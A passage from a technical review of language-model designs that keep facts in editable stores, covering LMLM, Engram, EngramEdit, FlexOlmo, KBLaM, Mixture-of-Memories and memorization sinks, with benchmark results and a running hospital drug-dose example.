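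Some of the wrong retrievals were understandable. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but at least five books have that title and the question was about a different one. Others were plain errors, such as retrieving a cinematographer and a photography magazine when asked about the director of a film called *The Photo*. In a typical missed lookup, the model was asked about the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle* and looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter.

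Forcing a lookup before every answer helped on most tests, and raised the same model's SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong.

When Co-LMLM finds no entry that is similar enough, it continues without one and may answer from its weights. LMLM's stricter "unknown" result at least shows that the lookup failed. In a hospital, a visible failure would be much safer than a guessed dose.

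Lookups also make answers easier to trace than citations do, because the retrieved value appears in the text at the point where the model uses it. But the retrieved value isn't always the source of the statement next to it. In a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, an LMLM queried the database for a manager's name and got back "Japan national team". It then wrote "Shinji Ono", which must have come from its weights. Software could detect this kind of mismatch by comparing the retrieved value with the words that follow. The same check would be harder for a long answer based on several documents.

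### Comparison with ordinary retrieval

Unlike an LMLM, retrieval-augmented generation gives documents to a model that has already memorised many facts. Feldman and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 360 million weights, trained on web pages. Their simple retrieval system used keyword search to find four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
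|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model with retrieval | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with retrieval | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

Co-LMLM was better on obscure subjects and difficult questions, while ordinary retrieval was better on quiz questions and especially on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues had found the same pattern with LMLM. They explain that the T-REx statements come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search will almost always find the right passage. Combining Co-LMLM with retrieval gave the best results on all four tests. A better search program would probably improve the retrieval results, and so would a larger model, because small models have trouble using long passages.

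Combining the database with documents makes sense for a question that needs both background and a precise figure. The documents can supply the explanation and the database the number. But a fact that an administrator has deleted from the database may still be in one of the documents, which brings back a problem that LMLM was supposed to solve.

### Has anyone swapped in a specialist database?

Apparently no one has tested replacing the whole database with one on a new subject, such as the contents of a drug handbook. Feldman and colleagues built their databases from Wikipedia, FineWeb-Edu and TOFU's fictional author profiles. Their closest test compared the same model with two large databases, one built from Wikipedia and one that also covered web pages. The model predicted text from web pages poorly with the first and much better with the second. Adding almost two billion entries from the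 web hardly affected its predictions of Wikipedia text, so the search could still find the right entries among many irrelevant ones. But this test extended the database to more general knowledge rather than replacing it. Zhao and colleagues did replace the whole database for their MQuAKE experiment, but only after training the model on questions of the same kind.

Outsiders could try it, because the researchers have released the larger model and an accompanying database, as lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW* describes. To set up the assistant for Hospital B, its makers would run the annotation models over the handbook and load the resulting entries. A simple entry such as "first dose of gentamicin → 7 mg/kg" would fit even the original LMLM format. The rule that lowers the dose for patients with kidney disease would be harder to fit, because that format's three fields (entity, relation and value)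 leave no obvious place for a condition. Co-LMLM could store the whole phrase, but someone would have to check that the model retrieves the exception when it applies. The annotation models were also trained on encyclopedia articles and educational web pages, so they might not mark the right things in a dosing table.

The makers would probably also want to fine-tune the model to answer doctors' questions suitably. Fine-tuning Co-LMLM changes the hidden states that serve as queries, so they may no longer match a database prepared with the earlier weights. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. LMLM should be less affected, because it writes its queries in words and a separate embedding model matches them to the database.

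A bigger obstacle is that the method has to begin before the model has learned the facts. A company can add retrieval to a model it already has, but masking facts during later training does not remove those already in the weights. The company would have to annotate its training text and train a new model from scratch. For LMLM, annotation took about 1.5 times as much computation as training a standard model, and training with the queries then took 1.7 times as much. The finished model took 2.2 times as long to produce each token, although the researchers had not tried to speed it up.

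It is also unknown whether the approach works for larger models. A model with 360 million weights has limited room for facts, so it has a lot to gain from a database. A model hundreds of times larger could memorise a fact from the few sentences that the annotators missed, and could infer other facts from those it has already stored. It might then retain far more than these experiments suggest, even if trained with the same mask.

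## Engram: a lookup table of learned memories inside the model

LMLM and Co-LMLM depend on a program that marks the facts in the training text. Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2026, needs no marking. It gives a language model a large table of learned numbers and a fixed rule for finding the right rows. The numbers come from training, so nobody chose them or can read them. The largest LMLM or Co-LMLM model has 360 million weights, and DeepSeek already uses Engram in a model about two thousand times that size.

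Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that language models waste computation working out things they could look up. They reproduce an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first layers represent a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 represents a royal title, layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and layer 6 Diana herself. The phrase nearly always means the same person, so the model repeats this work each time for the same result.

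### From three tokens to a row of numbers

The software first removes differences between tokens that rarely affect meaning, such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. Then, at every position in the text, it takes two sequences, the last two tokens and the last three. The remaining vocabulary could still form nearly a million billion three-token sequences, too many for a table to have a row for each.

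Engram therefore *hashes* the sequence, which means turning it into a row number by fixed arithmetic. Every token already has a number. In a toy version with 101 rows, the rule could multiply the first token's number by 31, add the second's, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. Tokens 17 and 42 then lead to row 64, because 17 × 31 + 42 = 569 = 5 × 101 + 64. Token 2 followed by itself also leads to row 64. Engram reduces the effect of such collisions by using eight hash rules for each sequence length, each with its own table. If another rule multiplies by 37 instead, the two pairs go to rows 65 and 76, so their combined results still differ.

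The software joins the sixteen rows it has fetched into one list, *e*. The same tokens always produce the same list, so "Princess of Wales" leads to the same rows in an article about Diana as in one about Catherine. A *gate* therefore compares the list with the hidden state *h*, which also reflects the earlier text, and sets how much of the list enters the backbone, the main network of the model:

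*α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d )*

Here *W_K* is a set of trained weights that converts *e* into a list of length *d*, the same length as *h*. RMSNorm rescales a list so that its numbers have a typical size of 1, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another set of weights, *W_V*, converts *e* into the content itself. The model multiplies this content by *α*, mixes in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds the result to its hidden state.

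If the two rescaled lists are unrelated, their dot product is about 0 and the gate is half open, at 0.5. In a model where *d* is 2,560, a small change in their similarity changes the gate a lot. Ignoring some learned scale factors, a cosine similarity of 0.05 (on a scale from −1 to 1) gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07.

Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate for sample sentences. It opened widest at the ends of names, such as "Alexander the Great", and of stock phrases, such as "By the way". Their model has eight gates per token, and they plotted the ones that fitted this pattern best, so the others may follow it less closely. The table evidently holds familiar wording as well as knowledge, since "By the way" is not a fact.

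### Why the table can sit in ordinary memory

Models normally keep their weights in graphics processor (GPU) memory, which is fast but scarce and expensive. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can calculate them before the network starts. It fetches the rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the GPU works on the first layer. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights, kept entirely in ordinary memory, to a model with 8 billion, and the model processed only 2.8% fewer tokens per second. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving the table to a larger pool of cheap memory.

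*Memory layers*, an older kind of table inside a network, lack this advantage. A memory layer compares the hidden state with a set of learned keys and fetches the values whose keys match best, so the software can't identify the rows it needs until the computation reaches that layer. A memory layer can respond to meaning, though, while Engram responds only to wording. In Engram, "First dose of gentamicin" and "how much gent do we start with" lead to different rows, although an embedding search would treat them as similar.

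### A comparison with equal numbers of weights

Many large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design. Each layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the model's weights are not used for any given token. Cheng and colleagues trained a model of this kind with 72 experts per layer for the router to choose from. They trained another with 55 and used the weights this saved for an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights. Both models had 26.7 billion weights in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Another model kept the 55-expert design but had a larger table of 18.5 billion weights.

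| Test | No table | 5.7 billion in table | Gain | 18.5 billion in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 | 76.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 | 60.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 | 21.2 |

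The largest gains are at the top of this list, though one would expect them at the bottom if the table mainly stored facts. Two Chinese exam benchmarks don't fully fit this pattern, with gains of 4.0 and 4.7 points. The largest gain overall, 7.5 points, was on a test about classical Chinese poetry, where fixed wording probably helps a method that looks up phrases. The larger table improved results on PopQA, but it also made the whole model larger.

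Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the layers that the table saves. They compared hidden states in the two models of equal size and found that layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled about layer 12 of the model without it. If the backbone identifies Diana in an earlier layer, it has more layers left for the rest of the question. This could be especially useful for chained questions, which models often get wrong because they identify the intermediate subject too late.

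The table also helped the model read long texts. Its score rose from 84.2% to 97.0% on a test in which it must find several items hidden in a long document. An assistant that works from a drug handbook might therefore benefit more from Engram's help in reading the handbook than from any doses stored in the table.

A table can replace only some of a model's experts. In smaller experiments, the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and varied the split between experts and table. Models predicted text best when the table got 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. As the table's share grew beyond that, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss, because too few experts were left to do the computation.

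### Disconnecting the table

Cheng and colleagues blocked the table's output in a trained model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with TriviaQA lowest. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where it is given the relevant passage. They conclude that the table is the primary store of the model's factual knowledge.

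They caution that the model never trained without the table, so blocking the table may cause errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. They therefore concentrate on the two kinds of test at the extremes.

Their conclusion is one of two plausible readings. The facts may be in the table, so blocking it removes them. Or many may be in the backbone, which relied on the table to recognise names and can't reach the facts without it. For example, if "Princess of Wales" fetches nothing, later layers may fail to recall what their own weights contain about Diana. Under either reading, trivia scores would collapse and reading comprehension would change little. The second fits better with the tiny gain on PopQA and the finding about saved layers. Co-LMLM's removal test was easier to interpret because its training had deliberately kept the marked facts out of the backbone.

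DeepSeek has put the design to use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report on the model of that name, describes a backbone of 552 billion weights and another 196 billion in Engram tables, divided evenly between two of the model's 40 layers. Each of the two layers looks up the last two, three and four tokens, with eight hash rules for each length, which makes 48 tables in all. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, which gives the total of 196 billion. The software fetches the rows from ordinary memory in the background. The tables make up about a quarter of the model, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments.

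### Correcting a fact with EngramEdit

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of table to correct facts without changing the backbone. The main difficulty is that the table has entries for phrases, not for facts. A fact can involve many phrases, each of which can also occur in questions about many other facts.

The method first has the model rephrase the fact in four other ways, with different words before the subject's name. Then, much as ROME does, it searches for a single change to the table's output at the last token of the name that makes the model give the new answer for every phrasing. Finally, it divides this change among the table entries that the phrasings use.

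Suppose a model has to learn that the violinist Clara Hofer comes from Graz, and that each word is one token. At "Hofer", the phrasings "the birthplace of Clara Hofer" and "where was Clara Hofer born" share the two-token entry "Clara Hofer". Each also has a three-token entry to itself, "of Clara Hofer" or "was Clara Hofer". Say that each phrasing needs a total change of 1. (A real change is a list of 3,072 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each.) If *s* is the change to the shared entry and *p₁* and *p₂* are the changes to the private ones, the method minimises

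*(s + p₁ − 1)² + (s + p₂ − 1)² + 1 · s² + 0.1 · p₁² + 0.1 · p₂²*

The first two terms measure how far each phrasing is from its target, and the others penalise changes. The shared entry has a penalty of 1 and the private ones have a penalty of 0.1, because short and common phrases turn up in more unrelated text. The private changes are equal by symmetry, so both are written *p*. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *s* = 0.2*p* and 1.1*p* = 1 − *s*, so *p* ≈ 0.77 and *s* ≈ 0.15. Each phrasing gets *s* + *p* ≈ 0.92 of the change it needs.

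A sentence that mentions "violinist Clara Hofer" gets only 0.15, which is the purpose of the penalties. But a new phrasing of the birthplace question, such as "from which town does Clara Hofer come", also gets only 0.15, so the model may well still answer "Salzburg". The method therefore generates extra phrasings. On one benchmark, corrections carried over to 97.0% of new phrasings with these extra phrasings and 75.0% without them.

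EngramEdit doesn't alter the trained table either. It stores each change in a separate list under an exact token sequence, and the software adds the change whenever that sequence occurs. Edits to different phrases therefore cannot collide, and an engineer can switch off any edit. The old association remains in the model, so the method is no better than ROME for erasing personal data.

### How far a correction reaches

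Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, of which 31.4 billion are in a table. The model averages the rows fetched from the table with the token's own embedding, without a gate. They derive a version of the method for gated tables like DeepSeek's but do not test it.

They made 2,000 corrections, one batch after another. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, for example that the French actor Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. ZsRE contains ordinary questions and their correct answers. The last column gives the best result among the other methods for each row.

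| Test | Before | EngramEdit | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, original wording | 9.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| CounterFact, new wording | 11.2 | 97.0 | 67.1 |
| CounterFact, other subjects | 86.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| ZsRE, original wording | 36.9 | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| ZsRE, new wording | 36.5 | 93.7 | 79.0 |
| ZsRE, unrelated questions | 41.6 | 38.3 | 49.9 |

The scoring was lenient. On CounterFact, a correction counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. The ZsRE test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of each answer, a practice that Yang and colleagues found had inflated earlier results in model editing. The advantage over other methods is still convincing because all the methods were scored the same way.

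The average loss on unrelated ZsRE questions is small, but it understates how many correct answers became wrong, because editing also made a few wrong answers right. Of the unrelated questions the model had answered correctly before editing, it got about 13% wrong afterward. On CounterFact it lost only 3%, mostly on questions that happened to contain a phrase whose memory had been edited to change another fact.

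MQuAKE, the benchmark of chained questions, is stricter because the model has to write out its answers. After the edits, the model answered about 6% of the 3,000 cases correctly when it had to reply at once. When it could reason step by step, it answered 37% of the two-step cases correctly, 20% of the three-step and 15% of the four-step. Its overall score with step-by-step reasoning was about 25%, nearly three times that of the best other method.

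Step-by-step reasoning helps so much because the model can only look up entries in the table using tokens already in the text. If someone asks about the river in Clara Hofer's home town, the question does not contain the word "Graz", so the model cannot fetch an entry for it. Once the model has written "Clara Hofer was born in Graz", it can use that word in the next lookup. Niu's small networks did not need this written step because they could read their shared memory again in later layers.

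Corrections can also interfere with one another. In a longer run of 5,000 edits on CounterFact, only 433 facts shared an entry with another edited fact, but 48 of the 49 failed corrections were among them. This is worrying for a hospital, because its first dose, maximum dose and dosing interval for gentamicin would all go into entries that end in "gentamicin", whereas benchmark edits are mostly about different subjects. Neither CounterFact nor ZsRE tests whether correcting one fact about a subject damages other facts about the same subject.

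### Tracing an answer to an entry

An Engram row is a list of numbers that many phrases share, so nobody can find a dose by reading the table. *ExplicitLM*, the 2025 proposal for a memory bank, instead stores its entries as token sequences, which software can turn back into words. A pharmacist could read such an entry and correct the figure. To change an Engram table, someone has to use an optimisation program and test the result by asking questions.

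Tracing which rows the model used is easier than reading what they store. The hash rules are fixed, so software can record which rows the model fetched for each token and how far each gate opened. For an ordinary answer, this record shows which phrases contributed but not what fact the model took from them, and part of the answer will have come from the backbone.

Cai and colleagues also ran a causal test on corrected facts. After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, the model preferred the new answer for 5,850 of 6,000 prompts. When they switched off only the changes for the fact in question, fewer than five on average, the preference reverted to the old answer for 5,228 of those prompts. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes affected none of them. An engineer at a hospital could use the same procedure to check whether an answer depends on the pharmacy's latest correction.

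### Exchanging the table for another field's

Like a kNN-LM's keys, the numbers in an Engram table have meaning only for the model they come from. To adapt a model to a new field, researchers have therefore added a table rather than replaced one.

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, attached small Engram-style tables to finished Qwen3 models and trained only the new parts. After training on 1,000 medical exam questions, the score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 53.7% to 55.8%. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, reached 57.1%, but the table better preserved the model's other abilities. When they trained a model with 8 billion weights to classify news articles, LoRA with standard settings reduced its score on legal reasoning from 71.9% to 44.7%, whereas the model with the added table scored 72.5%. The model still retrieved something from the table for more than a quarter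 of the tokens in unrelated text, but the resulting change averaged only 0.08% of the hidden state's size.

In principle, an engineer could train one such table for each field and attach whichever is needed, but Hou and Wang leave that experiment to future work. *Lngram* (2026) reports less encouraging results on side effects. Training only its added memory raised a small Qwen3 model's scores on two specialist tests, from 50.6 to 55.7 and from 78.0 to 79.4, but every adaptation method in the comparison lowered the model's general scores.

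Some newer designs make the table easier to inspect. *Memory Grafting* (2026) fills a table with hidden states from a finished model and stores each one under its exact token sequence, so an engineer could at least list the phrases it covers. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) replaces the learned numbers with counts that a person can read. For each short sequence of tokens, its table lists the tokens that most often came next in a collection of text, each with a score. If "the dose of gentamicin is" occurred ten times and "5" followed it six times, "5" has a score of 0.6. The model adds up its own representations of the listed tokens, weighted by their scores, and uses the sum as an extra input.

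This table can change without training because its counts can come from any collection of text. Magnusson and colleagues built tables for mathematics, biomedicine and law and tried them in a model with 1 billion weights that had learned with a general table. They blended the old and new scores in various proportions, up to complete replacement. The model predicted the reference answers better in all three fields when the specialist table supplied a quarter of the blend, the only proportion they report as doing so. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose on average in mathematics and law, but results in biomedicine were mixed. The gains were small, about the same size as those from adding the general table originally.

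This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a swap test with a table of this kind, and it worked best as a partial swap. A partial swap would be a problem for Hospital B. Suppose the general table gives "5" a score of 0.6 and "7" a score of 0.2, and the hospital's handbook always has "7". With a quarter of the weight on the handbook, "7" rises to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40, but "5" still scores higher, at 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. An engineer could open the row and correct the scores by hand, which Magnusson and colleagues suggest but did not test. Even then, the row would be only one input to the backbone, which may have learned 5 mg/kg in its own training.

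## FlexOlmo and KBLaM: knowledge modules added to a shared model

Training fills an Engram table from all of a model's texts at once, so nobody can remove one newspaper's contribution and leave the rest. FlexOlmo keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the network. KBLaM works on a much smaller scale and gives each fact its own entry. Both add knowledge to a general model that is already trained.

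### One expert for each data owner

Hospitals, banks and publishers have text that would improve a language model, but they can't give it to the model's developer. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each owner train on its own computers and contribute only the resulting weights. The project comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Developers normally train the experts and router of such a model together on all the data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains a private expert separately. Every owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies the public model's feedforward networks and trains the copy on private text while the frozen originals run alongside it. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen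 networks, the experts should also be compatible with one another. In a smaller version with three private experts, the average score was 46.7 when the experts were trained alongside the frozen networks and 38.8 when they weren't. The public model alone scored 36.9.

For each expert *i*, the router has a list of numbers *rᵢ*, which it compares with the token's hidden state *x*:

*score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ*

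The owner initializes *rᵢ* by averaging the embeddings of 1,000 private documents, then adjusts it while training the expert. A news publisher's *rᵢ* therefore gives high scores to text that resembles news. During training, each private expert is compared only with the public expert, never with other owners' experts, so it might later be chosen for too much text. The negative number *bᵢ* lowers its score to prevent this. For example, if the news expert scores 2.3 on a token and the public expert scores 2.0, a *b* of −0.5 lowers the news expert's score to 1.8, and the public expert is chosen instead.

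To join the experts, an engineer puts all the lists into one router. At each layer, the finished model runs the four highest-scoring of its eight experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. To withdraw an owner's data, an engineer deletes that owner's expert and list, with no further training. An operator could also leave out an expert for only some users, so that, for example, a firm's internal files affect answers only for staff who may read them.

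### Results with seven modules and after removing one

Seven collections of text, including news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts, stood in for the private archives. The joined model has 37 billion weights. The middle column shows scores for a copy of the public model trained further on only the collection that suits the test.

| Test | Public model | Trained further on one collection | All modules joined |
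|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

The joined model gets most of each specialist's gain without the losses that specialising causes on other tasks. For example, further training on code lowered the score on MMLU's exam questions from 55.9 to 29.5, while the joined model scored 60.4. The joined model averaged 52.4 over all the tests, which is 24% higher than the public model's 42.4, although the paper's abstract gives an improvement of 41%.

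Keeping the data apart does reduce performance. In the smaller version, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same pooled data averaged 51.5. But the ordinary model needed about twice as much computation, and when given the same amount as FlexOlmo, it trained on half the data and averaged 46.3.

The researchers report removing only one module, the one trained on news. The score for writing news fell, and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This is little evidence about knowledge, because another language model graded the articles on journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. A better test would use questions about events that only the news collection covered. FlexOlmo's design is a stronger argument for it, since no other expert trained on the deleted text. But the public model or another owner's module may contain the same facts.

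Sharing weights instead of text can still leak some of the text. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had them continue each one ten times. The joined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for a model trained further on mathematics alone and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on them. A rate of 0.7% would be far too high for patient notes, and the researchers advise owners of sensitive data to use *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

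### KBLaM: one key and one value for each fact

If Hospital B's pharmacy changes one dose, the hospital has to retrain its FlexOlmo module to update the dose. With KBLaM, it would replace a single entry. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024) developed KBLaM at Microsoft Research and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025.

KBLaM uses the language model's attention, which computes a *query* from the current token and compares it with a *key* for each earlier token. The better they match, the more of the earlier token's *value* the model adds to its hidden state. KBLaM supplies extra keys and values derived from facts.

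The facts are triples of a name, a property and a value, much like LMLM's. For the triple "gentamicin, first dose, 7 mg/kg", an embedding model turns "The first dose of gentamicin" into one list of numbers and "7 mg/kg" into another. Two small sets of weights, called adapters, convert these lists into a key and a value for each layer. Only the adapters and the weights that compute queries for the facts need training, while the language model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, stays frozen.

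If *s* is the match between the query and a key, each fact or earlier token gets this share of the result:

*share = exp(s) / Σ exp(s), summed over all facts and all earlier tokens*

Suppose the gentamicin fact has a match of 3, an unrelated fact has a match of 0, and the only earlier token has a match of 1. Their shares are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, so the model mostly adds the value for "7 mg/kg". With thousands of facts, even poor matches would together outweigh the question. KBLaM therefore multiplies each fact's exp(*s*) by 100 and divides it by the number of facts.

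An engineer can add, delete or replace a fact without recomputing the others, because each fact's key and value depend on that fact alone. A model can also save its calculations for a long ordinary prompt, but the calculations for each token depend on the tokens before it, so an edit near the beginning means redoing almost all of them.

Because the facts are independent, KBLaM never compares them with one another, and its computation grows only linearly with their number. Microsoft's *Introducing KBLaM* equates 10,000 facts with about 200,000 tokens of text. If those tokens are in the context window, the model compares each one with all the tokens before it, which makes about 20 billion pairs per layer. For a question of 50 tokens, KBLaM compares each token with the 10,000 facts and with the rest of the question, which makes about 500,000 pairs. Doubling the number of facts would quadruple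 the 20 billion but only double the 500,000. With *M* facts and *N* question tokens, the number of comparisons KBLaM makes is proportional to *(M + N) × N*.

A later method, *AtlasKV* (2025), reduces this further. The computation it needs for the facts grows with the cube root of their number, so a thousand times as many facts need about ten times as much computation.

### Where KBLaM works and where it fails

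Wang and colleagues trained the adapters on 120,000 triples made up by GPT and tested them on 15,000 more. Each triple gave the description, objectives or purpose of an invented thing, so the model could not already have learned the answers. When asked about one fact, the model usually gave the right triple the most attention, even among many others. Its answers were about as good as those of a model with every triple as text in its prompt. That comparison stops at 200 triples, the most the text version could fit in memory. On one GPU, KBLaM handled more than 10,000 triples with little loss in performance, although its language model's context window is only 8,000 tokens.

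KBLaM did worse on triples taken from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, than on invented ones. Its answers kept the general meaning but changed the wording and details more. They were still better than the same model's answers without any facts. Wang and colleagues think more varied training data would help, which is plausible because the Enron triples looked very different from the invented ones.

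A more basic problem is that KBLaM compresses each value into a fixed-length vector, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not reproduce names and numbers precisely. A description of a software tool can be reworded slightly and still be correct, but a drug dose such as 7 mg/kg must be exact, so on this evidence KBLaM would be a poor way for a hospital to store doses.

KBLaM also learned to refuse to answer when it had no relevant fact. As the number of facts grew, it increasingly refused questions it could have answered, though less often than the model with the facts in its prompt. Its training did not include questions that need one fact to find the next, so correcting a fact might not change answers that depend on it indirectly. Microsoft says KBLaM is not yet ready for use at scale.

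Deleting every fact from KBLaM's store turns its attention formula into ordinary attention, so what remains is the original Llama 3. KBLaM therefore passes only half of the removal test, because disconnecting the store does not harm the model's other abilities but also does not remove anything Llama 3 had already memorised.

### Mixture-of-Memories: changeable facts outside the router

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines trained memories with a list of facts written as questions and answers. Two networks, one in the style of MLP Memory and one in the style of Memory Decoder, are attached to a frozen language model, and a router sets how much each contributes to every token. The networks are for knowledge that stays the same, while facts that may change go into the list, which the router does not control.

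The researchers kept the list outside the router because the router trains before anyone has written the new facts. The list is empty during training and doesn't help, so the router learns to give it almost no weight and keeps doing so once the list is full. To test this, they connected the same full list both ways. It raised scores on three sets of questions by 0.75 to 1.23 points inside the router and by 7.87 to 8.86 points outside it.

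In the final design, the software searches the list once per question and finds the closest entry. A small statistical model then estimates whether that entry's answer is correct, using features such as how closely the questions match and how far the entry is ahead of the next best. If the estimate is high enough, the software mixes the stored answer into the prediction:

*p = 0.2 · p_networks + 0.8 · p_list*

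The list puts all its probability on one token at a time, so the token's final probability is at least 0.8 and it is always chosen. The system therefore copies the stored answer exactly, and would give "7 mg/kg" without KBLaM's risk of a wrong number.

To test updates, Lu and colleagues picked 200 questions that the system got wrong and wrote the right answers into an empty list. The share answered correctly rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama 3.1 and to 99.5% with Mistral. They also asked each system 200 questions it had been getting right. One of these 400 answers changed, with the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* going from the correct 2017 to "May 11, 2018".

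These results are excellent, but the test was easy because the researchers asked the 200 questions in the exact wording of the entries. It doesn't show what happens when a doctor phrases a question differently. None of the facts replaced an older entry either. A pharmacist who added the new gentamicin dose without deleting the old one would leave two entries with the same question. The researchers also expect more wrong matches as the list grows. The system retrieves one answer per question, so it could copy the dose per kilogram but has no step for multiplying it by a patient's weight.

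### Training knowledge into removable neurons

FlexOlmo needs a whole expert for each source, which is impractical for millions of them, and no expert learns from another owner's text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, instead train one model on everything and try to make the memorised details collect in neurons that an engineer can switch off. (A neuron is one of the small computing units in a layer.)

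The first attempt let repeated documents change only a reserved group of neurons. The other neurons then learned nothing from those documents, and the model became worse at predicting text in general. Removing the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on them.

Their solution was to keep 70% of the feedforward neurons active for all documents and use the rest as *sinks*. Each document has an ID that switches on its own fixed selection of sinks. All documents train the shared neurons, so whatever these learn about one document's exact wording tends to be overwritten by the next. Sinks are off most of the time, so they are overwritten less and the exact wording builds up there. Once the sinks predict a document well, training is less likely to store its wording in the shared neurons too.

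In a small experiment, the researchers repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model memorised them almost perfectly, with a loss near zero. With the sinks switched off, the new model's loss on these stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so much of the memory remained. It predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unseen text. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong IDs, but it worked much less well at 50%.

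This removes memorised wording from all documents at once. To remove one chosen source, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan gave each source a fixed set of sinks in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a 1-billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determines which 100 sinks the article uses. Two articles share one or two sinks on average, but about 75,000 articles use each sink. The model therefore stores an article's details in a combination of sinks rather than in neurons used only by that article.

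To remove an article, the software switches on the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The researchers measured what remained by dividing the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as retained if the ratio was above 1. For facts that occurred in several articles, the ratios hardly changed. For facts found only in the removed article, most fell to nearly 0. Some stayed high, but a model trained without the article also got those right, presumably by inferring them from other text.

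A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 groups of web pages. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted their text no better than a model that had never trained on them, and prompts designed to extract the text were no more successful. The researchers then trained the model on part of the books, and it relearned the rest no faster than the model without the books. The same attack reversed NPO's forgetting within 10 training steps, although NPO had passed the forgetting test on TOFU's invented authors.

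The model's general ability did not suffer. It averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Both scores are low, though, and the method is untested on larger models or with the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

In the main comparisons, the researchers told the model which article's sinks to use. An assistant would have to work that out from the question, and this retrieval step could fail. Changing the selection of sinks also leaves every weight in place, so anyone who has the model and the rule for choosing sinks could switch the article back on. The researchers note that an engineer could permanently set the article's sinks to zero, but they did not test this. Zeroing them would also remove one or two sinks from many other articles.

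### Replacing a source or replacing a fact

| Design | What an engineer can remove | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | One owner's whole collection | Which modules processed each token |
| Natively unlearnable model | A source defined before training | How an answer changes without the source |
| KBLaM | One fact | Which facts got the most attention |
| Mixture-of-Memories | One question and answer | The entry that the system copied |

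Removing a whole source works well when a publisher's licence runs out or a hospital leaves a joint project, because nobody has to list every fact in the archive, which would be infeasible for millions of articles. It doesn't suit correcting a dose or handling a request from someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whose name could appear in any owner's collection. Ghosal and colleagues list requests that match no predefined source as an open problem.

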